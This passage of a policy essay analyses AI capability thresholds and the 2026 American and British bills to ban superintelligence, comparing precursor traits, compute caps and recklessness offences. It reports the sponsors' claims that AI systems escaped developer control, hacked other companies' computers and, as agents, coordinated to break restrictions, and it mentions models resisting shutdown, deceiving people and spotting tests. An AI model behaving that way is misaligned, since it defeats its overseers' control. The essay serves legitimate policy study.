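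|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | The chief executive and an internal officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group |
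| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | The model helps attackers with limited resources enough to add severe expected harm | The company's own governance bodies |

None of these thresholds is a test score. The companies use scores as evidence, together with experts' opinions and trials that compare people working with and without the model. A verbal threshold fits the danger better than a number would, but words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the judgment of the person deciding, who may also be responsible for releasing the product.

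When Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. It is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability, so both companies acted on a reasonable doubt. They could do this because the consequence was extra security and limits on use, and the products still went on sale.

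California's SB 53 makes company thresholds part of the law. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its policy in February 2026. Allowing such changes keeps the definitions current, but also lets a regulated company relax a threshold as its model approaches it.

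### Ways to make a capability line easier to prove

Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest if they have a legal right to adequate access. They would need the settings customers use, a version without safeguards, and a guarantee that the developer will not keep the hidden test questions. The EU has part of this right because the Commission has the power to test models itself. Outsiders can still miss an ability, especially when the developer knows the model better, so the law should also require the developer to hand over its own test results.

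A safety margin is useful against small errors. Google DeepMind, for example, uses early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches a dangerous level. But correcting for a bad test setup can require a very large margin. Gemini 4 Argon's scores in the standard and adapted setups differ by almost 48 points. A legislature relying on the standard setup would have to lower its line to about 27% to catch a model with the same gap that scores just 75% in the adapted setup. That line would have covered Claude Opus 5 in July. Requiring a realistic setup would be more sensible than correcting an unrealistic one with a margin.

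Margins must also allow for the time between tests. At METR's doubling rate, a time horizon roughly triples in six months. A regulator that tested once a year would need a very wide margin, or it would often be late to find that a system had crossed the line. It would help to retest after major updates and when someone publishes a much better harness.

Using several tests makes the result less dependent on one set of questions. If a law covered any model that passed at least three of five tests, a developer whose model would pass all five could not avoid the law by weakening it on only one. But a test harness that discards the model's reasoning could lower all five scores. The tests should therefore differ in method as well as in questions, and some should involve people trying to do realistic work with the model.

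Experts can consider reasons for a low score that a formula leaves out, such as refusals or signs that the model treated the task as a test. They can also be wrong about where the technology is going. The ARC Prize Foundation expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI systems, but in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Experts can also disagree about a threshold written in general terms, as with the pathogen rules. Making test results a legal presumption, and letting experts hear evidence against it, would provide some certainty without making the score final.

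A threshold relative to the best current models removes the need for a permanent number, but it still depends on accurate scores. Suppose a law covered every model within ten points of the leader on ARC-AGI-3. In March it would have covered all four models tested at launch, because all scored below 1%. In the standard setup in November, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been covered if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, but not if Claude had scored 81.2%. In the adapted setup, six models in ARC Prize's list were within ten points of a perfect score, and the test could no longer show how far ahead any of them was. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, so a relative rule based on these scores would need a new test less than a year after the old one appeared.

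## Two 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, a term for future AI that would surpass human reasoning. Neither bill has become law. The sponsors had to define superintelligence without an existing example to check the definition against, and they had to stop developers before anyone built it. Both bills therefore restrict precursors, meaning abilities or activities that might lead to superintelligence. Those restrictions would affect companies long before the ban itself.

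### The American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released with the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" people's across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

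The introduced bill seems to set a slightly higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The difference between matching and exceeding human performance could decide whether the ban covers a model already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could have used that statement under the earlier "match or exceed" wording. Under the later wording, OpenAI could reply that matching human performance is not enough for the ban to apply.

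Neither version specifies which people a system must be compared with, the same problem that "human performance" raised on ARC-AGI-3. It is also unclear how to count domains. A developer could divide intellectual work into hundreds of narrow tasks and point to the many that its model still fails.

The words "can easily be modified to exhibit", like the similar phrase in Executive Order 14110, prevent a developer from avoiding the definition by leaving out the last round of training. The phrase matters more in a ban because it also affects what a company must do to a model so that it no longer meets the definition. The sponsors want a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But if a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks and someone else can quickly undo that training, the model can still "easily be modified", so it still meets the definition of superintelligence.

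"Easily" is also vague, because a change that is easy for a leading laboratory might take a university team a year. It is unclear, too, whether adding software around a model, which can greatly raise its test scores, counts as modifying it.

### Six precursor traits

The bill also bans some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it lists six such characteristics. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

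Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the traits:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

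The remaining trait may be the ability to resist shutdown. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that the bill would ban systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

As described, several of these traits have no minimum level. Almost any language model can write a convincing lie, and a biology model might give a weapons designer a little help. Under their frameworks, AI companies at least consider whether the help is significant. Since one trait is enough for a system to be banned, the broadest trait determines how far the ban extends, however carefully Congress words the others.

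Stan reports that the bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define by compute, as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU's threshold is the same figure. The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

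The pause and the precursor list each cover some models that the other misses. An American model trained as efficiently as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 would fall outside the pause, but the ban would still cover it if it could hack into computers. The pause applies to a large model even before anyone has tested it.

### Whether the American ban covers today's models

Schlangen's main objection is that, by the sponsors' own account, the ban covers models already in use. In their September press release, the sponsors said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, so a laboratory would be breaking the law by possessing such a model.

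Other evidence also supports the claim about research. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" it, without that qualifier. However, "automate" could mean doing one step of the work or all of it. Many ordinary coding assistants already automate some AI research by writing experimental code at a person's request.

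The sponsors appear not to have answered this objection directly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Neither statement explains how a widely used model with a listed trait could remain legal.

The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover today's leading models. They base their case for the bill on recent events, including reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems had escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies' computers. They also say that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", Casar said in the announcement. If the sponsors think that some current models are too powerful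 to control, they would want the definition to cover those models.

But anyone who gives this reply can no longer say that the bill is mainly about a future technology. A ban on possessing existing models would require companies to withdraw products that millions of people use, and Congress should debate that openly, under an accurate name. The bill would also need a transition period, because a company would still possess a banned model while its engineers removed the forbidden trait.

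The penalties make the wording more important. The sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious risk that one knew of or ignored. After the sponsors' public statements, a laboratory would find it hard to claim that it had never considered whether its models might automate research.

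### The British definition

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants countries to prohibit superintelligence, produced a draft of the British bill in May 2026. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group had help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill in September, and the wording may have changed since the draft.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can defeat or get around the relevant human authorities. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

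The British definition does not compare systems with human intelligence, so it avoids arguments about average people and numbers of domains. It would exclude a system that beat every scientist at chemistry but could not threaten the state. The American bill might cover that system if it did equally well in other fields. But the British definition might include a narrow system that nobody would call superintelligent, such as a program that could only shut down the electricity grid and evade the intelligence services.

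The definition could also cover different systems over time without an amendment, because better cyber defences could take a system out of it and weaker ones could bring it in. That keeps the ban close to its purpose, but a developer would have to know how well the government can defend itself, which is often secret. A regulator also could not safely test whether a system can defeat an army or a police force, so a court would have to rely on experts' opinions and on tests of narrower skills.

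Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a speech in favour of the British ban that described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The British bill's definition reflects this concern with national sovereignty. The American bill's definition also covers a threat to government, but adds a comparison with human ability.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into three kinds and treats each differently.

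| Precursor | What the draft names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute, with no amount given | Designated suppliers must record who receives it, how much and, if known, for what purpose |
| Skill | Cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against material improvement |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally engage in it |

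The draft defines "compute" as the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI, so it monitors hardware rather than counting the operations in a training run. It sets no numerical limit on either, so developers could not stop just short of one, and the monitoring rules would not become obsolete as chips got faster. The Home Secretary would decide which suppliers to regulate and how large a customer's share of a supplier's capacity must be before the supplier routinely reports it. A customer could split its orders among several suppliers to keep each share small, but the suppliers' full records would let officials add the orders together.

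The skills count only if a system has them "independently". A system can still meet this test if a person's involvement is nominal, or if the person only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions. So a company could not take a hacking system outside the definition by having an employee press a button before each attack.

The draft requires the Home Secretary to set precautions that developers must take to avoid material improvements in these skills. The precautions must include filtering training data and ensuring that training does not reward the forbidden behaviour. They must also address harmless abilities that might carry over to a listed skill. Programming is an obvious candidate, since understanding software well makes it easier to break into.

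An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity for the skill. The government may specify tests and thresholds, but a court could treat the results only as evidence. This is a sensible precaution against a badly chosen test, because the setup can change a score so much. The draft does not make clear what a new model should be compared with. A model has no skill when training starts, so even one that ends up weaker than its competitors has improved from that starting point. Comparing it with the company's previous model would give a different answer, and comparing it with the best model on the market would give a third.

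Inspectors could test a company's system and forbid the company to watch the test or keep the questions. That would make it harder for a developer to train a model to score low on a particular test, but it would not stop a model from recognising that it was being tested.

### Intention and recklessness in the British draft

The draft makes it an offence to intentionally carry out activities designed to develop superintelligence, or to help develop it. Activities designed to help include any "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill. A security firm might therefore commit the offence without wanting superintelligence, by training a model to break into computers on its own so that clients could find weaknesses. The firm could not defend itself by citing the intended benefits, because the draft rules out that defence.

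A separate offence covers people who act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing or helping to develop superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove that there was a substantial risk, and that the person failed to consider it properly or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

The risk would normally be very hard to prove, because nobody has built a superintelligence and so nobody can calculate how often a particular kind of research leads to one. To get around this, the draft requires the court to presume that a substantial risk existed if a person's activities produced, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a listed skill.

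Suppose a company improves its general model and then finds that it has become much better at hacking. A prosecutor could use test results to establish the improvement, and the law would then presume the risk. The court would still have to examine how the company dealt with that risk, including any failure to act on warnings or test results. Company emails and test reports would show what staff knew and when. The model's ability would therefore be part of the evidence about the developer's state of mind, but it would not prove recklessness by itself.

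The prosecution could use a defendant's failure to take the prescribed precautions to prove the rest of its case. If that failure was materially connected with the risk, it would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption of risk has no such qualification, so it is unclear whether a defendant could rebut it. Because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, a court would probably look for a way to allow rebuttal.

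The presumption makes the offence usable, but it could rest on weak evidence. An expert might call a rise from 10% to 15% on a hacking test meaningful, and the law would then presume a substantial risk of superintelligence from a change that may have had nothing to do with superintelligence. This would be reasonable grounds for inspecting the company or ordering it to pause, both of which the draft allows, but not a strong basis for a criminal conviction.

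A common worry about capability laws is that developers will avoid looking for dangerous abilities, and ControlAI has a good answer to it. Under its draft, failing to give a risk proper consideration can itself be reckless, so a company that chose not to test its model could still be liable. The draft also provides for a self-reporting scheme, meant to let people disclose accidental results without fear of prosecution, but it would protect only those who could show that they had taken the prescribed measures.

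Individuals could be liable for their part in a company's offence. To escape liability, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who honestly believed the project was harmless could still be liable if they had not taken those steps.

### A research assistant that starts to automate AI research

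Suppose a company says it is building a research assistant for scientists. During testing, engineers find that the model can think of a better training method, write the code, run the experiment and use the results to improve its successor. The table shows how the two bills would apply to the project, using press descriptions of the traits in the American bill.

| Situation | American bill | British draft |
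|---|---|---|
| The company plans an assistant that will run experiments approved by people | Paused if training would use 10^25 operations or more | Allowed if staff approve each material stage and take the required precautions |
| Tests show that the model can automate AI research | Banned, whatever the company intended | No offence from this result alone |
| The company keeps the model but does not use it for AI research | Still banned, because possession is enough | Probably allowed |
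| The company lets the model choose and run AI experiments without advance approval | Banned | An offence if intentional, with up to life imprisonment |

Under the American bill, the company's description of its product has no effect on whether the system is banned, but it could affect whether anyone goes to prison. Before the tests, staff could argue that they neither intended nor disregarded the result. After reading the report, they would know what the model could do and would find it much harder to excuse keeping it.

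The answer is less obvious under the British draft because it lists automated AI research as an accelerant, not a skill. The presumption of substantial risk applies only to improvements in skills, so a prosecutor could not rely on it merely because the assistant had become good at AI research, even though this is the ability that might bring superintelligence closest. If the assistant had also become better at hacking, the presumption would apply. The Home Secretary could add AI research to the list of skills with Parliament's approval.

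The British bill defines an accelerant as an "objective", so its rule on automated research depends mainly on what the company is trying to do. A company breaks the rule if it intentionally enables an AI system to carry out AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

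The company could therefore avoid the definition of autonomy in research by having an employee approve each research plan, even if the model writes hundreds of pages and the employee reads only the summary. The draft disregards nominal human involvement when it defines the skills, but its definition of autonomy in research lacks that wording. A court might still refuse to accept a meaningless signature as approval, but it would be better to use the same wording in both definitions.

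The list of AI research activities is also broad. It includes designing and optimising specialised hardware for training and running AI, so a chipmaker that let software lay out new processors without approving each stage might be running an illegal accelerant. The American bill's phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" raises a similar problem, and the bill has fewer details to help a company work out whether it is complying.

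Unlike the rules on dangerous pathogen research, neither text puts work that "seeks" a dangerous result in the same category as work that "achieves" one. The American bill bans a system for what it achieves and uses intention or recklessness to decide who is guilty. The British draft punishes a company for seeking automated AI research, but an unexpected result can be punished only under the recklessness offence.

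### Compute limits in proposed international agreements

A company could also move its work abroad. ControlAI's draft does not punish activities wholly outside the UK, but it could cover a foreign training run if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK. Both bills direct their governments to seek an international agreement. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

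Several proposals for such an agreement rely on a compute limit, because inspectors from different countries may find it easier to agree on a number than on what counts as superintelligence. A 2025 draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, proposes a limit 1,000 times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, along with a limit on how fast a finished model may compute.

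The table adds the American bill's pause for comparison. The calculations use Epoch AI's compute estimates and assume the same chips as in the earlier coding-model example, running at half their peak speed.

| Limit | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips | Existing models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 2.3 days | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP (American pause) | 23 days | GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
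| 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre) | 6.4 years | None of these five |

An agreement that set the limit at 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training new models on the scale of many already in use. It would leave a wide margin for better training methods, but inspectors would have to detect much smaller operations, since about 1,000 chips could finish a run of that size in 23 days. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is easier to monitor because a developer would need a huge data centre to reach it in a reasonable time. It is also far less cautious. All the models in the table are below it, and the sponsors believe some current models are already too powerful to control.

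Better training methods would gradually bring the two limits closer in effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take 10^24 in three years. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues found, the same drop would take about six and a half years. To slow this down, the MIRI draft would also restrict research on more efficient training methods. That creates another definition problem, because governments would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary computer science.

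### Naming precursors, capping compute or setting a standard

Supporters of a ban disagree about how to define it. A list of precursors covers the feared abilities directly, but those abilities also make current products useful. A company cannot easily build a model that is excellent at writing software but poor at finding security flaws, or one that helps with all scientific research except research on AI.

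A compute cap avoids these distinctions, but it becomes less protective each year unless governments lower it. That may be acceptable for a temporary pause. A permanent ban would need a way to lower the cap, and any country that wanted to continue development would have a reason to block the change.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, prefers a broad standard. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) criticises the version announced on 3 September as too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He also warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". People usually worry about companies gaming rules, but officials can exploit vague wording too. A government could decide that a disfavoured company's model had a forbidden trait and ignore the same trait in a competitor's.

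Marcus would accept a temporary pause and a new AI agency, and recommends wording by Aguirre. Under Aguirre's standard, developers could keep building narrow tools and systems expected to be well below the frontier in software, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

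This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is unclear, the developer is denied permission, but nobody faces prison. Developers would have a reason to look for ways to control advanced systems, and if researchers found one, Congress would not have to repeal a permanent ban. Aguirre's standard also concerns combinations of abilities, so a chatbot that can deceive people but is otherwise limited would probably be allowed.

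But it leaves a great deal to the authority. "Sufficient" control could mean almost anything until officials had decided several cases, and an authority might approve everything if it were weak or nothing if it were hostile. Like the EU's moving standard, the exemption for systems below the frontier could later let through models that are still dangerous. It therefore needs a fixed danger threshold as well as a comparison with the frontier.

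Some advocates of AI safety want a smaller first step. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was needed. In November Casar also began promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said it might win Republican support.

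A narrower bill would avoid disputes over deception and weapons but depend completely on the trait hardest to separate from current practice. Casar pointed to the existing bill when asked how a narrower one would work. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. ControlAI's definition of automated research would be a better starting point because it is based on who chooses the research goals and methods and whether a person approves them beforehand. Congress could then debate how much control people must keep, without having to ban every system that speeds up AI research.
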